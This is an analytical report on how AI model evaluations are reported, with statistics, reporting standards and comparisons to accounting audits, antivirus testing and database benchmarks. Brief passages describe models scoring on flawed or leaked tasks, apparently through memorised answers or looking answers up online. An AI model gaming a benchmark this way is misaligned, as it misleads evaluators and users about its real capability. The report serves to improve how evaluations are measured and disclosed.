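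(score − score from guessing) / (highest possible score − score from guessing).

On a test with four choices per question, guessing gives 25%, so a score of 62.5% becomes 50% after rescaling to count 25% as zero. Epoch found errors in 43% of the problems in the main tiers of FrontierMath's first version. It therefore treats 57% as the maximum score, so a score of 40% becomes about 70%.

This assumes that a model can't pass a faulty task, which isn't always true. *How good is Mythos?* discusses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI audited 138 of them and found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). A model that solved only the sound problems could score at most 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the flawed ones. The post suggests that it had memorised some answers, while Anthropic says memorisation isn't a primary explanation for the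 improvement.

Epoch also uses the highest result for each benchmark when a model has results at several effort levels or from several providers, which pushes scores up. This suits an index meant to show the upper end of what a model can do, but the highest of several results is partly luck. Epoch states the rule, so readers can take it into account.

Because Epoch publishes its code, outsiders can also add a model that it hasn't rated. Point Estimate did so for Mythos Preview and got 160.35. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and adding a few other benchmarks gave 161.5. Converting Anthropic's published score on its own version of the index to Epoch's scale gave 161. The post reports that SWE-bench Pro affected the estimate more than any other benchmark, and that leaving it out would lower the estimate by 0.9 points.

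### Two estimates of the same lead

The cybersecurity version of the index required more guesswork, which Epoch AI lists benchmark by benchmark. Epoch read some of the AI Security Institute's results off published charts. It also read XBOW's odds of success off a chart and turned them back into pass rates, using

pass rate = odds / (1 + odds).

Some tasks in ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, are impossible. Its creators told Epoch privately that 60% to 70% could be solved, so Epoch treated 65% as the maximum score. Epoch says any maximum of 50% or more gives similar results.

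Epoch also had to leave out Mythos Preview's success on the institute's "Cooling Tower" attack, because the index uses the average number of steps completed, which the institute hadn't published. The omission probably made Mythos Preview's lead look smaller than it was.

Even with the omission, Epoch's estimate of the lead over the earlier trend, about 7 months (range 3 to 13), was far larger than the 0.75 months Point Estimate had calculated from the cybersecurity results available in early May. Point Estimate's 90th percentile was 2.6 months, just below the bottom of Epoch's range.

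Most of the disagreement probably comes from the data. By June, Epoch could use ExploitGym and ExploitBench, two harder tests on which Mythos Preview had made large gains, as well as more results for the stronger checkpoint. Each range reflects only the uncertainty within one method and one set of benchmarks, not the chance that other benchmarks would produce a different estimate. Here, the choice of benchmarks mattered more than the uncertainty within either range.

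### Rules for figures that nobody measured

An evaluator should label a derived, estimated, interpolated or imputed figure where it appears, because people copy numbers without their footnotes. Zapier's leaderboard does this well by including the fallback in the model's name, so anyone who copies the whole entry also copies the label.

The evaluator should also state the assumption in enough detail for someone else to redo the calculation. For XBOW's cost ranking, that would mean reporting the price of each type of token and the number of tokens each model used. For a blended score, it means naming the fallback model and reporting how many tasks it took over.

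A range should reflect uncertainty about the assumption behind an estimate as well as random error. XBOW could have shown Mythos Preview's cost at the stated price and at half that price, which would have given readers a fair idea of where Mythos 5 stood when it came out. If the range comes from a statistical model, the evaluator should also recalculate it with a different set of benchmarks, as Point Estimate did when it removed SWE-bench Pro.

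Readers also need the result without the filled-in value, as in Vals AI's scores for Fable 5.1. They needn't worry about the assumption if the ranking stays the same. But if the leader changes, as it would in the worst case for Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, any headline that names a winner should also state the rule that produced that result.

When the range is too wide to support any comparison, the evaluator should leave the cell empty and explain why, so that readers don't mistake the gap for a poor result.

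## Missing methods and what a report must state

Readers can redo an evaluator's calculation only if they have its inputs. They can work out three different scores from Vals AI's counts for Claude Fable 5.1, but many partner reports give a percentage with little explanation of how the evaluator got it. Most of the missing details would fit in a paragraph, and each would help readers catch a particular kind of error.

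| What to state | What readers could then catch |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks | A lead that comes from a handful of tasks |
| Number of runs per task | A lucky run |
| Uncertainty | A gap small enough to be chance |
| Where the tasks came from, and when | Answers that were in the model's training data |
| Checkpoint, settings and safeguards | A score for a version that customers can't get |
| Harness, tools and internet access | Credit to the model for what its tools did, or for answers it looked up |
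| Budget | A ranking that changes when models can work for longer |
| Exclusions and refusals | A score that rose because the evaluator dropped failures |
| Baselines | A high score on an easy test |
| Grading method and its error rate | Failures that the grader passed |
| Estimates, labelled as such | An assumption that looks like a measurement |
| Ties to the developer | A stake in the result |

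### What a task count is worth

XBOW's reports show how much the first item matters, because they give the number of tasks for one test but not for another. Ziegler states that the visual-acuity test, in which a model must click the correct button, has 200 cases. Opus 4.7's score of 98.5% therefore means 197 correct clicks.

If a model gets a share *p* of *n* tasks right, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives a 95% confidence interval for its underlying success rate:

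(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For Opus 4.7's score of 197 out of 200, the 95% confidence interval runs from 95.7% to 99.5%. A week later, XBOW reported 97.5% for GPT-5.5 and said this was within the margin of Opus 4.7's result. If the test still had 200 cases, the models' scores differed by two cases, and readers can confirm that XBOW was right to treat them as level.

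They can't do this for the main result in the same post, GPT-5.5's 10% miss rate, because XBOW doesn't give the number of vulnerabilities. The table shows the intervals for that rate and for Opus 4.6's 18%, assuming three possible numbers of vulnerabilities.

| Known vulnerabilities | GPT-5.5, 10% missed | Opus 4.6, 18% missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% to 21% | 10% to 31% |
| 100 | 6% to 17% | 12% to 27% |
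| 500 | 8% to 13% | 15% to 22% |

GPT-5.5 is clearly better with 500 vulnerabilities, but with 50 the intervals overlap so much that the order is uncertain. The real intervals could be even wider, because the formula treats every vulnerability as independent, and several may come from the same application.

Comparing intervals is only a rough test when both models attempt the same tasks. A more informative test counts the vulnerabilities that one model found and the other missed. With 50 vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 would have missed 5 and Opus 4.6 would have missed 9. In the best case for GPT-5.5, it would have found everything Opus 4.6 found and four more. If the models were equally good, four such disagreements would all favor the same model one time in eight. With 100 vulnerabilities, the best case for GPT-5.5 is eight disagreements, all in its favor. Equally good models would produce a split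 that one-sided, in either direction, about one time in 128. XBOW could let readers run this test by publishing which model found each vulnerability, with code numbers in place of the vulnerabilities' names.

XBOW's May report on Mythos Preview leaves out even more, because it gives relative cuts in misses without the counts. If XBOW ran each case once, the 42% cut could mean that Opus 4.6 missed 12 vulnerabilities and Mythos Preview missed 7, or that they missed 120 and 70. The 55% cut with source code could be as small as a drop from 11 misses to 5.

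XBOW's criticism of the model has the same weakness. Ziegler reports script-safety scores of 77.8% for Mythos Preview and 81.2% for Opus 4.6, but describes the sample only as "a large set" of cases. If the scores came from separate samples, each sample would need about 1,080 cases for the gap to be statistically significant. Both models presumably judged the same scripts, so fewer cases might suffice, but readers can't tell whether the set was large enough.

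The UK's AI Security Institute did publish its counts for a simulated attack. Axios reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts (confidence interval 11% to 60%) and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 (6% to 51%).

An evaluator can also work out in advance how many tasks it needs. To measure a rate *p* to within *w* either way, it needs roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *w*².

Measuring a 10% miss rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 384 tasks, and measuring it to within 2 points takes about 864. Few companies have that many real vulnerabilities to test on. A company with 60 can still publish a useful result if it reports the confidence interval.

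### Repeated runs

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt. Tenable, a security company that tested Mythos Preview for Project Glasswing, got different numbers of issues and different severity rankings from the same prompt. Its paper *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* concludes that companies still need conventional scanners, which give the same result every time. Tenable sells security scanning, so it benefits from that conclusion, but the variation is a familiar problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that some variation remains even when evaluators turn off a model's deliberate randomness, partly because of how providers process requests in batches.

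Running each task several times reduces this noise, but can't make up for having few tasks. The standard error of a score from *n* tasks with *r* runs each is about

√((*B* + *W*/*r*) / *n*),

where *B* is the variance between tasks, because some are harder than others, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task. Suppose a model always solves 80 of 100 tasks and solves each of the other 20 half the time. With one run per task, the standard error is 3 points. Ten runs reduce it to 2.1, and no number of runs can bring it below 2. An evaluator that reports "1,000 trials" without saying that they were ten attempts at 100 tasks therefore makes its result look more precise than it is.

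### Errors that a larger sample doesn't fix

Adding more tasks does not correct a grader's errors. XBOW uses an automatic validator to check whether an exploit works. When it tested GPT-5, XBOW (2025) found that the validator occasionally accepted false exploits for cross-site scripting, an attack that runs the attacker's code in another visitor's browser. XBOW said it had to update its system to keep up with the model's creativity. If a validator wrongly passes one in five failed attempts, a true miss rate of 12.5% appears as 10%. The error could also favour new models, since a more inventive model may find more ways to get false exploits past a validator built for its predecessors. XBOW's GPT-5 report gives false-positive rates for several types of vulnerability, but the text of the Mythos report gives none.

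When people set the correct answers, readers need to know how often those people agreed. XBOW's staff labelled the scripts in the safety test by hand and chose cases close to the line between safe and unsafe. Ziegler writes that Mythos Preview "would often have a point" when it disagreed with the labels, because it followed the letter of the rules while Opus 4.6 followed their spirit. Some of its errors may therefore be disagreements about how to interpret the rules. If two of XBOW's experts would also have disagreed on 20% of the scripts, a score of 77.8% would be close to the experts' rate of agreement with each other.

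Newer models may also have read about the answers in their training data. If the maintainers of XBOW's test applications announced their fixes, a model trained after the announcements could have learned about the vulnerabilities from them. XBOW could check for this by comparing results on vulnerabilities announced before and after each model's training data ends. It would also help to know whether the agents could search the internet during the test, because the International Network lists looking up benchmark answers online as one way models get high scores without solving the task.

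The format of the questions can hide a difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested o3 and the older o1 on SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio later ran the harder version it recommends, in which a model has to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had said which format it used, but without an explanation of what the easier format might hide, readers would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

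Some scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Their comparison was flawed, though, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

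### Four guides to reporting

Several groups have written down what evaluators should report. The most detailed guide is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth one point. For example, an evaluator that used part of a longer test gets half a point for stating the number of questions and a full point for also explaining how it chose them.

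Everything has to be in one document, so readers don't have to look elsewhere for the method. The standard measures only how well a developer reports its tests. A developer could get full marks for accurately describing a bad test, but outsiders could then see that the test was bad.

In *Evaluation Cards*, from June 2026, a group of researchers called the EvalEval Coalition collect published scores in a database and flag what is missing. They check whether someone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable, but they give no grades. *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* explains that the project treats a missing detail as a claim the developer chose not to make, not as an error. This is polite but may assume too much, because a busy developer can leave something out unintentionally.

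The best-practice document from the International Network is mostly about how to run a test. It tells outside evaluators to record the model's version, the company hosting it, all the settings and the exact version of the test code, and to keep full logs. The host matters because the same model can have different capabilities on different hosts, for instance if one stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. The document does not cover the interpretation of results or tests of agents (XBOW's main benchmark is one), although it says that many of its practices also apply to agents.

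*What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution to a series by the same network (AAIMES), is shorter and covers every kind of evaluation. It asks evaluators to state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval for that score is 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

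The Canadian list suits partner evaluations best because it includes ties to the developer, which STREAM has no separate criterion for. But the list is too general to grade a report with, because two readers could easily disagree about whether a paragraph had "outlined the methodology". STREAM uses narrow questions specifically to reduce such disagreement.

### XBOW's Mythos report against STREAM

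McCaslin and colleagues expect that others could extend STREAM to cybersecurity fairly easily. The table applies STREAM to the text of Ziegler's report on Mythos Preview, covering only the web-exploit benchmark and taking "threat" to mean the intended use. Of the 28 criteria, 22 apply. The other six concern human graders and human baselines, which XBOW doesn't mention for this benchmark.

| Criterion | Met? | What Ziegler writes |
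|---|---|---|
| Capability and intended use | Yes | Finding exploitable vulnerabilities in live websites |
| Results that would show the ability is present or absent | No | No threshold |
| Example task and answer | No | None |
| Number of tasks | No | None |
| Task format and scoring | Yes | A validated exploit within 80 actions |
| Origin and checking of the answers | Partly | Known vulnerabilities in open-source applications; nothing on checks |
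| Identity of the automatic grader | No | None |
| Grading process | Partly | Requires validation but doesn't describe it |
| Accuracy of the grader | No | None |
| Exact model version | No | "Mythos Preview", with no checkpoint |
| Safeguards during the test | No | None |
| Prompts, tools and settings | Partly | Types of tool and the action limit; no prompts or effort setting |
| Performance figures | Yes | Relative cuts, with pass rates in a chart |
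| Uncertainty and number of runs | No | None |
| Results under other conditions | Yes | With and without source code and live-site access |
| Reason for having no human baseline | No | None |
| Other comparison | Yes | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with a reason for omitting Opus 4.7 |
| Conclusions tied to evidence | Yes | Separate conclusions for discovery, judgement and cost |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | No | None |
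| Predictions | No | Only a remark that models will increasingly find something |
| Time to interpret the results | Partly | Invitation about two months earlier; no testing dates |
| Disagreements over interpretation | No | None |

XBOW scores 8 points out of 22, with six criteria fully met and four partly met. Another grader could reasonably mark several of these criteria differently. For example, the "partly" for the grading process is generous, and STREAM's question about time to interpret results was written for developers.

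XBOW did well on the parts that require thought. Ziegler explains what the benchmark is for, tests the model under several conditions and gives a reason for leaving a model out. He omits details that would mostly take a few words to add, such as the number of tasks and runs, the checkpoint, and whether safeguards were on. Readers could find some background in XBOW's April reports, which don't count under STREAM's single-document rule, but those reports don't give the size of the benchmark either.

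XBOW does somewhat better against the shorter Canadian list. Ziegler states the purpose and many of the limits, describes part of the method, and discloses that Anthropic invited the firm. The main omissions are still the intervals and model settings.

### How common the gaps are

XBOW's result is not as unusual as it looks. Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed that developers had published by spring 2025. Two analysts graded most of the tests separately, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies could then object.

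OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and another of its tests met 8 of 22. The best results for Anthropic and Google were 11 of 23 and 5 of 19. Counted the same way, XBOW's benchmark meets 10 of 22. The comparison is loose because the subject and graders differ, but it suggests that a partner's blog post can be about as informative as a developer's formal report.

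Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one of the three companies, so each company could improve just by copying the others. Google gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human scores, and the other two did the reverse. No company gave an example question, fully described how it had prompted the model, or stated what results would have changed its conclusion. Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time.

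*Evaluation Cards* covers far more scores in much less depth. It examined about 50,000 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, usually the limit on answer length or the setting that controls randomness. For tests of agents, every record lacked the plan and the limits for the run. The project's live website has a lower figure. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that 78% of results lack at least one setup detail, in a collection of 134,652 combinations.

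These figures probably overstate how much evaluators leave out. The database takes many of its records from leaderboards and standard test software, so a setting that a developer gave in a long system card could be missing from the record. The comparison of developers with outsiders has the same limitation. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark on which both had reported a score, developers' records contained none of the basic settings and outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

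They also found that for 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences are surely due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sample size. But a reader with two conflicting scores and no settings for either can't tell why they differ.

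In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared reports by developers and outsiders. They scored 186 reports that developers published with a new model and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties, on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. A score of 0 meant that the report didn't cover the subject, 1 that it mentioned it vaguely, 2 that it gave a result but said little about the method, and 3 that readers could understand how the evaluator got the result.

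Developers scored 0.77 on average and third parties 2.64. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for third-party studies on each subject and kept only peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards. A paper about bias will describe its bias test in detail, while a developer's launch report gets a zero for every subject it skips. The averages therefore show that developers often leave these subjects out, but not that developers describe the tests they do run only a third as well as third parties do.

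The study also included interviews with ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies avoid reporting their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Developers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, so at least some omissions are choices rather than a lack of know-how.

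None of this research measures partner evaluators as a group. Reuel and colleagues considered joint evaluations by groups such as METR and Apollo Research but left them out because those evaluations cover other risks. Brundage and colleagues judge more broadly that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether someone softened or withheld negative findings. Every checklist here can miss withheld findings, since a report can meet all of STREAM's criteria for the tests it includes and still leave out a test that went badly.

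### What evaluators can keep secret

Evaluators have good reasons not to publish everything. Once test questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones, which is hard to explain except by memorisation. Test questions are also harder to keep secret than those in a school exam, because an evaluator has to send every question to the developer's servers to get an answer.

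Publishing some material would be dangerous. A detailed test of bioweapons knowledge contains questions and answers that could help someone build a weapon, and a full account of how testers got around a model's safeguards would show others how to do the same. Evaluators can also have commercial reasons to withhold material. XBOW's prompts and attack tools are a large part of what it sells, so it would be unreasonable to expect the firm to give them to competitors.

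Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content is the questions and answers, which should change regularly. The design is what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, a US college admission test, works roughly this way. Its owner keeps current questions confidential but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology does something similar for face recognition. It tests companies' software on secret images, publishes its protocols and error rates, and analyses whether the software works worse for some groups of people.

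HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, publishes nearly all its questions, model answers and scoring code so that anyone can check them, despite the risk that developers will train models on them. Supporters of full openness think evaluators should deal with leaks by writing new questions, while those who favor full secrecy think an accurate score matters more than letting outsiders repeat the test. For a partner evaluation, full secrecy is the worse choice because readers would have to trust a firm with a commercial tie to the developer, with no way to check its work.

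Truong and colleagues also treat as content the formula that combines results into a single score. They suggest hiding it because developers tuned their models to Chatbot Arena's known rating system. Hiding the formula would make gaming harder, but it would also let an evaluator change it after seeing the results without anyone noticing. For a firm like XBOW, which changed its main measurement from report to report, a public formula is probably worth the risk of gaming.

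An evaluator can still describe material it must withhold. The AAIMES Network suggests describing how the evaluator built and checked a secret dataset, perhaps with invented examples. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one real question, with sensitive details such as the name of a virus removed, since a single question adds little to the risk that models will be trained on the test. Under STREAM, a developer loses no points for withholding a dangerous detail if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. Partner evaluators could use the same arrangement for trade secrets. For example, an outside expert could read XBOW's prompts under a confidentiality agreement and confirm that XBOW gave each model a fair chance.

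XBOW could publish much of what it left out without such an arrangement. It can keep the names of its applications private and still publish how many vulnerabilities they contain, the years those became public, the number of runs and the validator's error rate. It could also release a few cases that every model now solves. The size of its visual-acuity test, 200, has been public since April 16, and knowing it doesn't help a model work out which button to click.

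## Independent auditing in accounting, product testing and software testing

Partner evaluators decide for themselves whether to publish a task count or a validator's error rate. In accounting, product testing and parts of software testing, written rules cover what evaluators must disclose and what ties they may have to the companies they judge. Many evaluators in these fields also depend on those companies.

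### Company accounts

A company listed on an American stock market must hire and pay an outside firm to audit its accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepts that payment but bans most other ties. Under the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, an auditor isn't independent if "a reasonable investor with knowledge of all relevant facts and circumstances" would conclude that it can't judge the client impartially. The SEC first considers whether the auditor and the client have shared or conflicting interests, and whether the auditor is checking its own work, acting as part of the client's management or arguing the client's case. These questions resemble IESBA's five threats, but the SEC adds a long list of specific bans.

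Members of the audit team and their immediate families can't own any of the client's shares, and the client can't invest in the audit firm. If the security startup RunSybil were Anthropic's auditor, the money it raised from a fund Anthropic partly owns would probably disqualify it.

An audit firm also can't have a direct business relationship with a client, except as a provider of professional services or as "a consumer in the ordinary course of business". So a firm may buy office software from a company it audits, and a firm that paid the list price for Claude could probably still audit Anthropic. Harvey would find it much harder to use this exception, because it builds its own product on Claude, gets new models early and supplies comments for Anthropic's launch pages.

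The SEC restricts ten kinds of non-audit service to stop auditors from checking their own work. An auditor may do a client's bookkeeping, value its assets or design its financial software only if it is reasonable to conclude that the audit won't cover the results. It may not manage any part of the client's business or act as its expert advocate in court. Audit partners can't earn extra for selling the client other services, and auditors can't accept a fee that depends on their findings. OpenAI's stated policy on paying outside assessors already meets this last rule.

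The partner who leads an audit must step aside after five consecutive years and stay off it for the next five. Some other partners may serve for seven years and must then stay off for two. The audit firm can keep the client indefinitely, whereas the factories in the Gujarat experiment had to change audit firms after three years. A new lead partner brings a fresh view but still works for a firm that wants to keep the client.

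The SEC also requires a cooling-off period before a member of the audit team can take a job overseeing the client's financial reporting. The period is nominally one year, but it must cover a full audit cycle, so the wait is often longer. If the client files its annual report every March 1, someone who works on the audit in June 2026 can't take such a job until March 2028. The SEC's *17 CFR § 240.10a-2* (2003) makes it unlawful for auditors to break the rules on cooling-off, other services or rotation.

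### Enron and the overseer of auditors

Many of these rules followed the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for the company. The telecoms company WorldCom, another Andersen client, collapsed in 2002. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, adopted in 2000, had already restricted more kinds of non-audit work, but it applied the limits on investments and jobs to fewer of an audit firm's staff and relatives. Congress went further in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

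The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms and discipline those that do poor work. Before then, oversight came mostly from accounting firms reviewing one another. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB, and the firms it inspects don't choose or pay it. The act also made a committee of the client's board responsible for hiring the auditor, instead of the managers who prepare the accounts.

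The PCAOB reported that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These rates are high for a profession with detailed rules and a full-time inspector. However, the PCAOB selects many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. An auditor can also reach the right opinion without enough evidence.

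Senior staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, cheated on PCAOB inspections by obtaining confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and reviewing that work first. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's case, which also covered cheating on training exams. An AI developer that sees a benchmark's secret questions before the test has a similar opportunity to cheat.

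In *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020), the SEC relaxed some of its auditor independence rules, saying it wanted to concentrate on the relationships most likely to threaten an auditor's judgement. *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022), published by the Texas accountants' society TXCPA, objects that the SEC ignored whether audit firms were obeying the existing rules. Refining the list of bans would do little good if firms were not obeying the existing ones.

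The bans on owning shares in clients and selling them consulting work also leave the main financial tie in place, because the client still pays the auditor. They can't remove the bias that Moore and colleagues found in auditors who merely imagined that a company had hired them. Removing that tie would take a change like the Gujarat reform.

### Product inspectors and laboratories

Product testers around the world use standards published jointly by two international bodies, ISO and IEC. The distinction between first, second and third parties comes from their shared vocabulary, ISO/IEC 17000. A third party must be independent of the product's supplier and have no interest in the product as a user. An AI company that takes no money or favours from Anthropic but runs its business on Claude still fails the second condition.

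A separate standard for inspection bodies, ISO/IEC 17020, divides them into three types in its 2012 edition.

| Type | Position | Whom it may inspect for |
|---|---|---|
| A | Has no part in designing, making, supplying, buying, owning, using or maintaining the kind of item it inspects | Anyone |
| B | A separate unit inside a company that does some of those things | Only its own company |
| C | Belongs to a company that does some of those things, but keeps inspection apart from them | Its own company or others |

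XBOW couldn't be a Type A body because its product runs on the models it tests. It couldn't be Type B either, because it publishes its findings for others. It could try to qualify as Type C, but it would have to separate the people who inspect models from those who build and sell its service. The type describes only an inspector's independence, so a Type C body can be as skilled as a Type A one.

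Laboratories have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17025, last revised in 2017. A manufacturer's own laboratory can qualify, but it has to look continually for risks to its impartiality, including commercial pressure, and show how it removes or reduces each one. This approach is more practical for a partner evaluator than the SEC's bans. Harvey, for example, could keep its business with Anthropic and explain how it protects its legal testers from pressure by the sales staff.

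A laboratory normally has to identify the item and the method in its report, give the test dates, and note anything it added to the method or left out. It must also mark any data that came from the customer, state the measurement uncertainty where that matters to the result, and say that the results relate only to the items tested. If a report on an AI model included that last statement, readers would be warned not to assume that a score for one checkpoint applies to the released version.

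These duties do little to stop customers from withholding results. The report usually belongs to the customer, and the laboratory must keep it confidential unless they agree otherwise or the law requires disclosure. A manufacturer can therefore pay three laboratories, receive an honest report from each and advertise only the best one.

### Antivirus tests

Makers of antivirus software use published test results to sell their products, and some pay the testers. Both makers and testers belong to an industry body, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). Jacob (2017), in *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards*, wrote that several controversies over published tests led to AMTSO's first set of rules.

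AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) sets out version 1.2 of those rules in full. AMTSO now checks tests against version 1.3, but the checklist in AMTSO's *Compliance Confirmation MRG Effitas Q2 2025* (2025) shows that the main duties remain.

Under version 1.2, testers have to give software makers a test plan between five business days and two months before the test starts. The plan states the test's purpose and method, how the tester will collect malware samples, and how it will score the results. It therefore serves largely the same purpose as preregistration.

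A software maker can become a "participant" in the test at no extra charge, but it must then disclose its conflicts of interest and any unusual difference between the product tested and the one its customers get. AMTSO uses the term "golden sample" for a version that is built to do especially well in tests and not given to ordinary users. The special version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in Chatbot Arena would fit that description.

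In return, participants may check how the tester set up their product and comment on the results. The tester may answer each comment once. AMTSO posts the comments on a public page, and the test report must link to it. A company can therefore dispute a result publicly without being able to change it. By contrast, OpenAI's older contracts let the company block publication.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) requires a tester to disclose its conflicts of interest, who paid for the test, what other services it sells to the products' makers, and how it obtained the products. If the customer who commissioned the test chose the samples, the tester must state this in the report. AMTSO wants readers to know about conflicts of interest, though it doesn't treat them as misconduct or even as a sign that bias is likely.

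A tester may also include a product against its maker's wishes, which is possible because anyone can buy a licence for antivirus software. Many makers don't take up the rights that AMTSO offers. In a test published in August 2026, only two of the eight makers were participants, according to AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026). The other six, including Microsoft, therefore had no duty to make a participant's disclosures.

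### How antivirus tests still flatter products

AMTSO states that its standard covers fairness and transparency but does not assure the accuracy of results. A test can comply with the standard and still show readers a flattering selection of products.

In 2025, the testing company MRG Effitas dropped Trend Micro from a test after the dispute period ended. AMTSO reports that Trend Micro had objected to the choice of product and wanted to stay out of the final report under the tester's opt-out policy. The final report covered seven other companies, and AMTSO confirmed that the test complied. Trend Micro may have been right about the product, but if companies can leave after learning their results, the remaining scores will tend to look better than the full group's. AMTSO at least publicly recorded the withdrawal, so readers can find out that a product is missing.

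The Polish testing organisation AVLab gives software makers even more influence over published results. Under its *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026), a maker can join a single test for free but pays a set fee to take part continuously. The fee covers detailed data, advice on fixing errors and the right to use AVLab's certificates and logos in advertising. After the test, makers see initial results and may opt out if they give a reason. If a maker disputes a missed sample, the two sides may agree to remove the sample, withhold the product's results or publish them without the product's name.

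Removing a single sample from a test can decide whether a product gets a certificate. From 2026, AVLab requires a score of 99.6% for its top rating, up from 99%. A product that missed two of 400 samples would score 99.5% and fail. If AVLab and the maker agreed that one of the missed samples was faulty and removed it, the product would score 398 out of 399, or 99.7%, and pass. The sample may have been faulty, but the maker has no reason to look for faulty samples among those its product caught.

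AMTSO's rule on odd results could have a similar effect. Testers must contact the maker if they see a serious anomaly. AMTSO's examples, a detection rate that falls from 90% to 0% and software that won't install, are both failures. Checking such failures is sensible, since results from a broken setup don't measure the product. But a tester who doesn't check surprising successes as carefully creates the same upward bias as XBOW's selective correction for step size.

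### Audited database benchmarks

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an association of computer and software companies, runs benchmarks for database systems. Companies usually test their own systems, which is first-party testing, but an auditor or a review board has to certify that the test followed the benchmark's rules before the TPC will list the result.

The TPC certifies individual auditors, who normally have to pass a written exam, work under an experienced auditor and get the approval of the member companies (TPC, 2024). The company being tested picks an auditor from the TPC's list, negotiates the price and pays the auditor directly. This has the same weakness as company audits, because auditors known to be lenient could attract more work. The TPC limits this risk by controlling who is on the list and by letting rivals check the result afterwards.

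The company must file a full disclosure report with enough detail for another member to recreate the result. These reports can run to hundreds of pages. Other members can challenge the result during a review period, which was sixty days for an older benchmark described in TPC's *Disclosure Requirements*. A company can't escape a challenge by quickly withdrawing its result. If it withdraws a result after a challenge, the public list shows this for 120 days, and then the record is available only to members.

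Rivals make useful reviewers because they understand the technology and gain from finding a mistake. They might also raise weak objections to delay a competitor, so a technical board considers each challenge and the members vote on the board's recommendation.

TPC auditors decide how closely to check each result, and a result far above earlier ones is one reason for a fuller check. Where the rules are ambiguous, auditors should choose the more conservative reading. Both instructions counter the tendency to investigate only disappointing scores. They would suit AI evaluations, where a faulty grader or a leaked answer can produce an unusually high score.

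The audit still covers only what the company chooses to publish. A company can run the benchmark many times and submit its best valid result. If it decides not to publish, it can hold the auditor to confidentiality, although the TPC encourages companies to let auditors discuss any rule violations they found.

### Nvidia's unofficial record

In June 2020, the chip maker Nvidia announced results from a well-known TPC benchmark for large data sets without having them audited. It said its machines had run the benchmark 37 times faster than the previous record holder on a small test and 19.5 times faster on a larger one. BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021) reports that, nearly seven months later, Nvidia still hadn't submitted an official result.

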